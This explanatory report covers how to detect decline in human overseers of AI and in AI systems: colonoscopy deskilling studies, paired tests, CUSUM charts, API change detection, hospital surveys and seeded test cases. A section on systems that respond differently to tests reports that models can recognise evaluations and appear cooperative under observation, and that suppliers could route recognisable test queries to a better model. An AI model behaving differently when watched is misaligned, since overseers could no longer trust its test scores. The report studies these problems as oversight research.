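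Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users who approve every step rarely need to interrupt, because they can refuse a step before it happens. Experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. If they had stopped watching, they should have interrupted less often. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session did fall from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, but the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, so the fall looks more like a reduced need to intervene than neglect.

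Several other things could produce the same pattern:

- Manual approval was the default, so some users may have wanted automatic approval from the start and taken a while to turn it on.
- People who reach 750 sessions are those who chose to keep using the product, and they may have trusted it more all along.
- Interruptions rise with the complexity of the task, so experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder work.

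The approvals and interruptions don't show how many of Claude's mistakes the users caught. *Looks Fine to Me* distinguishes how well people think they are overseeing an agent, what they do, and whether they catch its errors. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed flat from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. Because an interruption rate measures activity, it can be high even when users miss defects.

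Experienced users are probably right to give up approvals, which appear to be a weak check. In the later experiment, approvals stopped about one dangerous command in seven. The case for stepping in instead is less certain, because it works only if the user notices the problem in time, and the longest turns (those at the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic has also tried moving the check earlier. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the user reviews and edits the whole plan before the agent starts, which replaces dozens of small decisions with one larger one.

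A rise in automatic approval is now weak evidence of a user's trust because auto mode is the default on several plans. A screening model also handles most of the routine decisions now, so people get less practice at making them.

### Loss of unaided skill

Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after a machine takes over part of it. Skills weaken when people stop using them, but an overseer still needs them when the machine fails or gives a wrong answer that only someone who knows the work would recognise.

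The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

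*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off at random from day to day. The study compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, some in the three months before its introduction and the rest in the three months after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

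A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at the same time, and much else changed during this study. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 after it, including those with AI, over periods of about the same length. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a fall in adenoma detection, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

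The doctors may also have inspected the bowel more quickly, which would lower detection without any loss of skill. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), an appraisal of the study, points out that the study has no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. Some of the fall could also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The two centres that started with the highest detection rates had the largest falls.

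Something besides lost skill may have contributed to the decline in the study. In the months after AI was introduced, the detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, which was also below the 28.4% that the doctors had achieved before its introduction. A change in the patients or the pace of work could lower the rates both with and without AI, as could doctors searching less carefully in all examinations. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could also be due to chance.

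The study had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used AI, observed over the same months. If detection in such a group had fallen from 28% to 24%, AI would account for only about two of the six points. The random switching between AI days and non-AI days does not provide this comparison, because the same doctors worked on both.

Even if AI caused the whole drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that the abilities of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months. The researchers use this argument to dismiss other effects of passing time, but it also makes rapid deskilling less likely. They suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when it is off, which is closer to over-trust than to lost skill. A doctor used to markers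 on the screen may wait for them on days when there are none. In that case, the remedy would be to search properly, which the doctor still knows how to do.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published response to the study, prefer to speak of "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to others. They consider this harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities that staff need when the tool is missing or wrong. In their reply, the Polish researchers call their own work hypothesis-generating, and Sánchez likewise rates it as an early signal that needs confirmation.

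Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, with a target of at least 100 examinations per phase. The outcome was the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Doctors counted as inexperienced if they had done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial.

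| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. Neither group's rate after using AI differed significantly from its rate before. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three got worse.

The trial was prospective and more than three times the size of the Polish comparison, but it does not rule out deskilling. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. From a starting rate of 28.3%, that interval corresponds to a later rate between about 23% and 31%, so a loss of five percentage points remains possible. Three of the inexperienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. The inexperienced group was also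 still learning during the average of 17 months between the first phase and the last, and ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss. Like the Polish study, the trial had no comparison group that never used AI.

The two results may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary and fade once the AI is gone. Most people who oversee AI are in the same position as the Polish doctors. They work with the system every day and only occasionally have to manage without it, so recovering their skills after it is removed would be of little help to them.

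Colonoscopy differs from AI oversight in other ways. Even after they started using AI, the Polish doctors did almost half of their examinations without it. A lawyer who now only reviews machine-written contracts may never draft one unaided, and could lose more skill over a longer period. But checking a contract uses some of the same knowledge as writing one, so reviewing may also give the lawyer some practice.

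The usual proposal is to keep people practising. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and separate audits of how well staff perform with and without it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests regular exercises in which overseers do the underlying task themselves. How much practice is enough remains an open question, and the answer probably differs between skills people have had for decades and skills they learned recently.

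### Age and illness

Dementia, failing eyesight or the effects of a stroke can leave an overseer unable to do work they once did well, and rest or a refresher course won't restore the lost ability. Medical treatment sometimes can, as when surgery removes a cataract, so a medical assessment is worthwhile before anyone concludes that the decline is permanent.

The colonoscopy studies provide little evidence about ageing. In the Polish data, each additional year since a doctor graduated multiplied the odds of finding an adenoma by 0.98, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.96 to 1.01. Over 20 years, that interval compounds to between 0.44 and 1.22, which is compatible with a severe decline or a modest improvement. In Norway, the inexperienced doctors were about ten years younger on average than the experienced ones and found polyps in a larger share of their patients. However, they may have overestimated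 the size of polyps, and the two groups saw different kinds of patients.

Comparisons like these also mix the effects of ageing with differences in training between generations, and they leave out doctors whose decline led them to retire. Larger studies have compared death rates among the patients of older and younger physicians, but an average can't identify which individuals have declined, as cognitive screening is meant to do.

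A slow decline may be particularly hard to notice in someone who oversees AI. A surgeon whose hands have become unsteady gets worse results, but an overseer who approves everything will still make the right decision 99% of the time if the system is right that often. Their record will look almost the same as a good overseer's until they approve a mistake that causes harm and somebody traces it back to them.

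## Can repeated testing show that an AI system has declined?

An operator can give an AI system the same test every month if they clear its memory between tests, whereas a human overseer would remember the questions. This makes scheduled review easier to arrange for systems than for people. However, scores vary from run to run even when the system has not declined, and someone has to know the correct answers to mark the test.

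### The paired test

Suppose a system answered 70% of 1,000 test questions correctly when a company approved it, and 68% of the same questions after an update. The drop could be a real decline or chance. A paired test compares two versions on the same questions and counts only those where their results differ.

| | Updated version right | Updated version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 640 | 60 |
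| Old version wrong | 40 | 260 |

Let b be the number of questions that only the old version got right (60), and c the number that only the updated version got right (40). If the update did no harm, a result that changed is as likely to have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong. In that case b should behave like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin:

b ~ Binomial(b + c, ½)

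A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 tosses about 3% of the time. This p-value of 0.03 is below the usual 5% threshold, so the company would conclude that the system has got worse. The 3% is how often a harmless update would produce a result at least this bad, not the probability that this update was harmless.

Kübler and colleagues call this the exact one-sided McNemar test, after the statistician who published the original version in 1947. It is one-sided because it tests only for declines, which makes it more sensitive to them.

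A company could instead compare the two overall scores as if each version had answered its own random set of 1,000 questions. The standard error of the difference would then be

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 1,000 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 1,000) ≈ 2.1 percentage points

and the same two-point drop would look like noise, with a p-value of about 0.17. The paired test has a standard error of only about 1.0 point, because both versions face the same easy and hard questions and much of the luck in choosing them cancels out. But the company can run it only if it kept the result for every question at approval, not just the total.

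A valid test can still miss a real decline. If N is the number of questions, f the share whose result changes and δ the true drop in accuracy, the sensitivity is roughly

Φ(δ√(N/f) − 1.645)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 1.645 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 5%. With 1,000 questions, 10% of results changing and a true drop of two points, the sensitivity is 64%, so the company would miss about a third of such declines. Raising the sensitivity to 80% would take about 1,550 questions, and for a drop of one point it would take about 6,200.

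### A trial on compressed models

Kübler and colleagues tried the test on altered versions of Llama and Mistral models, using up to 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. They first checked for false alarms by rerunning Llama-3.1 8B with nothing changed, then with different serving software, on one chip instead of eight, and on another type of chip. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of results flipped, but about as many improved as got worse, and the test raised no alarm.

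It did flag all three models that the researchers had compressed to 4 bits. One of them, a version of Llama-3.3 70B, fell from 57% to 18%. The drop was much smaller when the researchers spot-checked the same compressed model on other serving software, so they suspect a bug in the software rather than damage from compression. Testing the weights on a developer's own machine could have missed this problem, which is a reason to test the system as users receive it.

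The smallest decline the researchers report as significant was in Llama-3.3 70B with 8-bit attention calculations and an 8-bit cache. Accuracy over 20,282 questions fell by 0.3 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.025. This p-value overstates the evidence, because the researchers ran three forms of the test and flagged a decline if any of them gave a p-value below 0.05. One form pools all the questions, another looks for the worst single benchmark, and the third combines the p-values from each benchmark. Using all three could in principle push the false-alarm rate as high as 15%, although it was lower in their simulations. Guaranteeing a rate of 5% would require a threshold of about 0.017 for each test, and none of the three p-values was below that. The evidence for the 0.79-point drop in the smaller Llama model is much stronger, with a pooled p-value of about 0.00002.

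There is still a good reason to use more than one form of the test. Another compressed version of the smaller model lost only 0.11 points overall, and the pooled test found no significant decline (p = 0.21). The test for the worst benchmark gave p = 0.014, which could mean that the damage was confined to one kind of question. Such damage would matter to a company that uses the model for those questions.

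Repeating a large test takes a lot of computing, but many of the questions add little. The researchers ran the original model ten times with a little randomness on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, and the result never changed on 5,604 of them. Leaving those out would shorten the test by almost half and still catch 89% of the flips caused by the 8-bit attention and cache. However, a new kind of fault could affect questions that ordinary noise doesn't.

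### Cumulative-sum charts

Monthly tests leave gaps in which a decline can go unnoticed, and false alarms accumulate. If a system that has not declined has a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, and the months are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. An operator who learns whether the system got live cases right can instead update a single running score after every case.

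A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart does this. The score S rises with each failure and falls with each success, but never goes below zero:

S ← max(0, S + w)

The operator investigates when S reaches a threshold, h. The weight w is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the result is if the system has declined than if it has not. Suppose a system normally gets 5% of cases wrong, and the operator wants to know if the rate has doubled to 10%:

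- for a failure, w = ln(0.10 / 0.05) = 0.69
- for a success, w = ln(0.90 / 0.95) = −0.054

Thirteen successes are enough to cancel one failure. At the normal error rate a failure comes about once in 20 cases, so the score keeps returning to zero. At the doubled rate it comes about once in ten, and the score climbs by an average of

0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054 ≈ 0.02 per case

With h = 4, the climb takes about 200 cases, but six failures in a row are enough to trigger the alarm.

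Raising h reduces false alarms but delays detection. With h = 4, a system that still has a 5% error rate would set off an alarm about once in 4,000 cases. With h = 5, it would do so about once in 11,000 cases, but detection would take about 50 more cases. An operator with 100 marked cases a day would probably accept the extra half-day.

The chart works best for the size of decline it was designed for. If the error rate rose only from 5% to 7%, the score would still tend to fall between failures, so the decline could go undetected for a long time. An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. Failures may have become more common because the model changed or because harder cases started to arrive.

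### Log-probability tracking

Both methods need marked answers, but a customer who only wants to know whether a supplier has changed the model can do without them.

Before producing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible token. Some suppliers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log probabilities, along with the reply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use these to monitor models through APIs, the interfaces that customers' software connects to. They send the letter "x", ask for one token back, and record the log probabilities of the most probable tokens.

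The values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the method averages several requests. For each of the n tokens that appear, it compares the average log probability before, aᵢ, with the average after, a′ᵢ:

D = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − a′ᵢ|

The researchers test whether D is larger than noise would produce by mixing the two sets of requests, splitting them at random many times and recalculating D for each split. If few random splits give a D as large as the real one, the model has probably changed. One letter is usually enough because most changes, such as further training or compression, affect weights throughout the model and so shift almost every output slightly.

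The researchers compared this with two other methods on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. The table's AUC is the chance that a method gives an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for testing a model hourly for a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
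| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Comparing the text of longer replies | 0.67 | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the first two AUCs overlap, so the clearest advantage is lower cost. Cost can determine whether anyone runs the tests at all. DailyBench, an earlier project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model as served by a particular supplier, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of monitoring. Because they had no independent record of when models changed, they flagged a change only when D exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations and was also large in absolute terms. This strict rule should produce few false alarms, but it would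 miss small or gradual changes.

Of the 37 changes, 34 were in open-weight models. A supplier can alter how it runs such a model or substitute another version, even though the published weights don't change. The count doesn't show that open-weight models change more often than others, because they probably made up most of the sample. OpenAI and xAI supplied only 33 of the 189 endpoints.

The researchers asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply. The other two said they could not share details, though one added that it makes changes regularly. Neither confirmed a particular detection.

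Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned log probabilities. A supplier can also withdraw the access the method depends on. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests there. To improve the method, the researchers suggest trying a CUSUM chart, citing a 1954 paper by E. S. Page.

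### Black-box tests

A black-box test uses only the text of the replies, so it works with suppliers that don't return log probabilities. But a small change in the probabilities rarely changes the text. If an update lowers the probability of "red" from 90% to 88%, a model set to always pick its most likely answer will still answer "red" every time.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* by looking for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied. On such a prompt, rounding noise can make the reply "red" one time and "blue" the next. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, so the same answer then appears every time. They also prove that as randomness in the choice of token approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit if the leading tokens are tied and shrinks to zero if they are not.

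The method finds tied prompts by sending many short inputs three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. It records 50 replies to each of five such prompts as a reference, and later sends each prompt three more times. An unchanged model with two equally likely answers to a prompt would give the same answer all three times a quarter of the time. It would do so on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks, which is why the method uses several prompts.

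In tests on altered versions of nine models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9. Hourly checks cost $2.20 a year, which is more than log-probability tracking but far less than the next-best black-box method, which cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. The method doesn't work on every endpoint, since the researchers found tied prompts on only 73% to 78% of the 131 commercial endpoints they tested.

They also checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. The public changelog of Together AI, a supplier of open-weight models, independently confirms one of these changes. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Customers who had not read the changelog would have been using a model they had never tested.

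### A change need not be a decline

The replacement at Together AI was a newer and larger model, so it may well have been better at many tasks. In another case from the log-probability study, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. The researchers attribute this to a superficial change in how the service converts tokens to text.

In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) sent 600 one-token requests to each of seven services running a DeepSeek model, including DeepSeek's own, and compared the replies with the probabilities that DeepSeek's service reported. All six outside services differed from this reference by more than chance would explain, while DeepSeek's own did not. But the size of the difference had little detectable relation to a service's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Seven services are too few to rule out a moderate relation,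 but the result shows that a statistically clear change can occur without an obvious loss of accuracy.

The average can also hide occasional large deviations, such as when a supplier sends most requests to working servers and a few to faulty ones. So Wu and colleagues generated 20 long replies from each service and measured how far each reply deviated from the reference model's predictions. StreamLake had the smallest typical deviation of the seven services but the second-largest extreme deviations.

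Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line work. DigitalOcean, the service with the largest extremes, passed 83% of the tasks that used the model least and 14% of those that used it most. The researchers suggest that a rare deviation has more chances to do damage in a long task. But tasks that need more output are probably also harder, and the gap between DigitalOcean and the comparison service did not grow steadily with use. The deviation tests and the benchmark also ran at different times, so the cause is uncertain.

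A change detector can also miss a decline caused by changes outside the system. If tenancy law is amended, a legal assistant's advice can become outdated while its reply to the letter "x" stays the same. These detectors are useful for deciding when to run a fuller test. An operator could check for changes every hour, run a paired test whenever one appears, and still schedule regular tests with up-to-date questions to catch declines with outside causes.

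### Missing and late answers

Someone must supply the correct answers for both a test and a CUSUM chart of live cases. Rao and colleagues cite research that found these answers are often late, costly or unavailable for deployed systems.

Late answers add to the detection delay. A hospital model that predicts whether a patient will return within 30 days can't receive a final mark until the 30 days have passed. If the model starts to decline on 1 March, the hospital won't have complete results for that day's patients until 31 March, and a CUSUM chart may need a couple of hundred more cases after that. Marking that needs an expert also delays detection. If the expert has time to mark only 20 cases a day, 200 cases take ten working days, even if the system handles thousands.

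Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome that the operator later uses to score it. Suppose a model warns that a patient is about to deteriorate, nurses intervene, and the patient recovers. The warning now looks like a false alarm in the record, so a model that helps staff prevent harm may appear to be getting worse. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues raised the related question of how a tighter link between monitoring and intervention affects the measurement of drift.

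### How test sets age

A test can become less useful while the system stays the same, for example because its answer key goes out of date. Suppose 30 questions in a 1,000-question legal test depend on a rule that has since changed, but the key has not. An updated model that has learned the new rule is marked wrong on all 30, while the old model is marked right. If each model also beats the other on 35 of the remaining questions, then b = 65 and c = 35, and the p-value is about 0.002. The paired test would show strong evidence of a decline, even though the updated model gives better advice. A key that was wrong from the start can cause the same error, because the test counts agreement with the key as success.

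Leaked questions tend to hide declines. Once a test has been public for a while, a new version of the model may have been trained on the test's questions and answers. In the earlier example, the updated model failed 60 questions that the old one had passed. If memorised answers turned 20 of those failures into successes, b and c would both be 40 and the evidence of decline would disappear, even though the model would be no better on questions that were not in its training data.

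A test also loses sensitivity when nearly every version gets the same questions right. If only ten of 1,000 results change, at least nine must be declines for the p-value to fall below 5%. Harder questions would help, but the operator can't add them to a paired test unless the old version has answered them too, and the supplier may have withdrawn that version.

As a precaution, the operator can have the approved version answer a large reserve of questions at the start and keep all its results. The operator can then test the current system on an unused part of the reserve each month without running the approved version again. Some answers will still go out of date, so someone has to check the answer key before each use.

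The test questions may also stop resembling the system's work. A bank that tested its assistant on single questions about accounts might now use it for hour-long conversations. The conversation-history study found that models can lose much of their accuracy over a long conversation. A small general test can miss faults that affect few users, which is one reason a company's evaluations may look normal while customers complain. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, it will affect only about eight questions in a test of 1,000.

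### Systems that respond differently to tests

Rao and colleagues report that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests than in use. They also cite a warning that a model could appear cooperative under observation and pursue other aims when it is unlikely to be caught. A paired test does not correct for this, because both scores come from test conditions. If a model works more carefully on anything that looks like a test, its score can stay the same while its ordinary work gets worse.

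A supplier could produce the same problem deliberately. Wu and colleagues describe a service that recognises likely test questions and sends them to the advertised model, but sends everything else to a cheaper one. If the test is a fixed public list, the supplier only needs to look for its questions. A secret list works for longer, but the supplier sees each question when the customer sends it. A request containing only the letter "x" is especially easy to recognise. The researchers consider these possibilities but did not catch a supplier doing any of these things.

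Marking a random sample of ordinary work makes it harder for a model or a supplier to tell which cases will be marked. It takes more work than rerunning a fixed test, because somebody has to work out the right answer for each new case. Privacy can also limit this approach, since real requests may contain medical or financial details that the markers have no right to see.

### How much monitoring takes place

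Participants in Rao and colleagues' 2025 workshops wanted trusted guidelines, ways to compare models systematically, and good sets of correct answers. One asked how to tell when a model becomes stale. Another said that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results, which is the problem the paired test addresses. Participants also mentioned the cost of long-term tracking and how hard it is to hire people who can do it.

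How often to test is still an open question, according to *New Report*, a summary of the findings by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the centre's parent body. No single interval is likely to suit every system, because a check that costs a few cents can run every hour, while one that needs an expert's time has to run less often. The workshops and literature review identify what practitioners find difficult, but they do not measure how many organisations monitor their systems.

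*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports, from surveys of US hospitals, that 71% used predictive AI connected to their patient records in 2024, for purposes such as estimating a patient's risk or scheduling appointments. The table shows what those hospitals said about checking it. A bias check tests whether a model treats some groups of patients less fairly than others.

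| Type of check | At least some models | All or most models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The 79% is encouraging only if a hospital's unmonitored models are the less important ones, which the survey does not show. Only 58% evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after launch. Nearly one in five did not know whether they did so at all, even though the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. If that person doesn't know, probably nobody there regularly acts on the results.

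Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. The survey did not ask about monitoring after launch until 2024, so it gives no trend for that. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to report local checks of accuracy and bias.

An earlier study in *Health Affairs* found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, Healthcare Dive reported. The study used data from 2023, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*. For that year, Chang and colleagues found that 80% had checked the accuracy of at least some models. The difference may lie mostly in what each study counted, because the *Health Affairs* figures are close to the 63% and 44% that Chang and colleagues found had checked all or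 most of their models.

These figures probably overstate how many hospitals could detect a decline. Hospitals reported on themselves, and only 51% of those invited answered in 2024, although the researchers weighted the results to compensate for differences between those that answered and those that did not. A hospital that reviewed a model only once, shortly after launch, could also truthfully report "evaluation or monitoring". The published results do not show how often hospitals repeated their checks, how large a drop they could have detected, or whether any withdrew a model as a result.

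## How can overseers be tested while they do the job?

An overseer who approves everything can still have a good record, and people remember old test questions. To find out whether an overseer still catches mistakes, an employer therefore has to supply new ones. It can hide them in the normal work as seeded cases, which are unannounced and have known answers, as airports do, or it can take the overseer off the job for an examination, as nuclear power plants do.

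### Fake threats in airport X-rays

Real bombs and guns are so rare in daily baggage screening that an airport can't judge its screeners by how many they find. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. It usually does this for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it had added one. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the fake, and if not, staff search the bag.

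The system records whether a screener detects each projected threat, and the screener's score is their hit rate, the share they detect. The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose score falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

It was uncertain whether the scores deserve that much weight until Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of records from one European airport, covering almost 1.2 million projected threats and 728 screeners.

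The researchers first asked how much of a score is luck, since some screeners happen to get easier images than others. They split each screener's results at random into two halves and checked whether the people who did well on one half also did well on the other. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners and 30% is chance. A standard formula predicts the reliability r₂ of a test k times as long as one with reliability r₁:

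r₂ = k r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) r₁)

The formula matched the airport's data well. In the first half-year, 93 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is good enough for comparing groups. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching 0.8 would have required 159 projected threats per screener, and reaching 0.9 would have required 357.

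By the last half-year, the same levels of reliability took far more images. Reaching 0.7 took 189 and reaching 0.9 took 728, which was more than any screener had seen. The average hit rate had risen to around 90%, so screeners differed less and the differences were harder to measure. They may have become more skilled, and they may also have come to recognise the images, because each type of machine had a library of only about 1,000 and the airport was certain to replace only a tenth of them each year.

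The researchers then compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which someone tried to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint in a bag. Screeners found the item 79% of the time. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding it, which would raise 79% to roughly 85%. The scores therefore help predict how well screeners detect real objects, but they overstate it, since screeners found a larger share of the projected threats than of the smuggled items.

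This is good evidence that seeded cases can rank people, but weaker evidence that they can reveal a decline. The researchers matched each covert test with the screener's average score over the half-year before and the half-year after, which would blur any change during that year. They suggest using the scores to compare performance over time, which seems reasonable, but they did not try it on screeners known to have got worse.

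### Rare threats and recognisable fakes

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which searchers detected a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. At 2%, they were less willing to report a target, which reduced both hits and false alarms, and they looked at fewer objects in each image.

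Seeding partly counteracts this. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, about one bag in 34 contained a projected threat, which probably kept the screeners more alert than real threats alone would have. But the scores then measure how well screeners perform when they expect a threat about every 34 bags. If the airport stopped seeding, their performance might decline, and the airport would no longer have the scores to detect it.

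Recognisable fakes distort the score too. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners at an international airport considered about a third of projected images unrealistic. Suppose a screener spots every unrealistic fake and 80% of the rest. The score is

⅓ × 100% + ⅔ × 80% ≈ 87%

If the screener then finds only 65% of realistic threats, the score falls to about 77%. The fakes inflate the score and make the decline look a third smaller than it is.

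The instant feedback can also mislead screeners. If nearly every threat a screener has seen was a projection, they may take a "no projection" message to mean the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues therefore advise airports to keep running covert tests, which teach screeners to expect real objects.

A hit rate also ignores false alarms, so a screener who rejected every bag would score 100%. The airport's system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, which can't be used to count false alarms because staff reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized liquids. Some systems for checked luggage show prerecorded images of whole bags instead. Airports can then include harmless bags to measure false alarms, and remove images that look wrong before screeners see them.

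### Seeded cases for people who review AI outputs

The method would transfer fairly directly to the reviewer who approves or blocks 400 agent actions a day. The employer would collect actions that turned out to be dangerous, adapt them to look like current work and add them to the queue. Software would block these test actions even if the reviewer approved them, so a fake command to delete customer records would delete nothing. It would log each decision and then tell the reviewer that the action was a test. The employer should also add some harmless actions that look alarming, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by blocking everything.

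A seeded case for a lawyer who checks machine-written drafts might be a draft with an invented citation. Someone would have to make sure the draft never reached a client.

AI errors are more varied than guns and knives, which makes the library harder to maintain. A new model may make mistakes that the old one never made, so a reviewer could catch 95% of last year's errors and still miss most of this year's. The employer would need to add new errors whenever the model changes. It would also need to make each case fit the surrounding work, since reviewers would recognize a command about a project that nobody is working on as a test.

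Anthropic ran the closest published experiment, planting one dangerous command in each tester's session. One command per tester can show how a large group performs, but it can't identify which members have declined. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) found only one directly relevant result in the narrower field of investigations that use public sources, and it came from a sample of ten. Expert reviewers accepted adversarial cyber-threat reports as often as authentic ones, so their measured ability to tell the two apart (d′) was zero.

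No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tracked individual human reviewers of AI by repeatedly giving them seeded cases, as airports do with their screeners. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that research on what overseers do in real settings has only begun. Yet 74% of the 86 deployed systems in a study by Pan and colleagues, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), relied mainly on human evaluation.

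### How many seeded cases are enough?

Suppose an employer requires reviewers to catch 90% of dangerous actions and wants to know whether one of them has slipped to 80%. It accepts a false-alarm rate of 5% and wants a sensitivity of 80%. If p₀ is the required rate and p₁ the degraded one, the number of seeded cases is about

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

= [(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.1]² ≈ 69

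At 20 seeded cases a month, that takes three to four months. The employer could investigate anyone who misses 12 or more of the 69. A reviewer who still catches 90% would do that about 4% of the time, and one who catches 80% would do it about 75% of the time. (The sensitivity is slightly below 80% because the number of misses has to be whole.)

A single month's score is much less informative. A sound reviewer misses two cases in 20 on average, but a reviewer who has slipped to 80% still has about a one in five chance of missing two or fewer. Smaller declines take longer to confirm. A drop from 90% to 85% takes about 250 cases, or more than a year. Comparing a reviewer with their own earlier score, instead of a fixed standard, also takes more cases because chance affects both scores. Detecting a drop from 90% to 80% this way takes about 157 cases before and 157 after.

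Seeding more fakes would speed this up. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, a reviewer with 400 actions a day would see nearly 12 fakes daily and reach 69 in six working days. At 30 seconds a check, that takes about six minutes a day. But if one real action in 2,000 is dangerous, the fakes would outnumber the real dangers by 58 to 1, and the reviewer might start to treat anything that isn't a fake as safe. For quick approvals, the faster result is probably still worth that risk, as long as the employer runs an occasional test without instant feedback.

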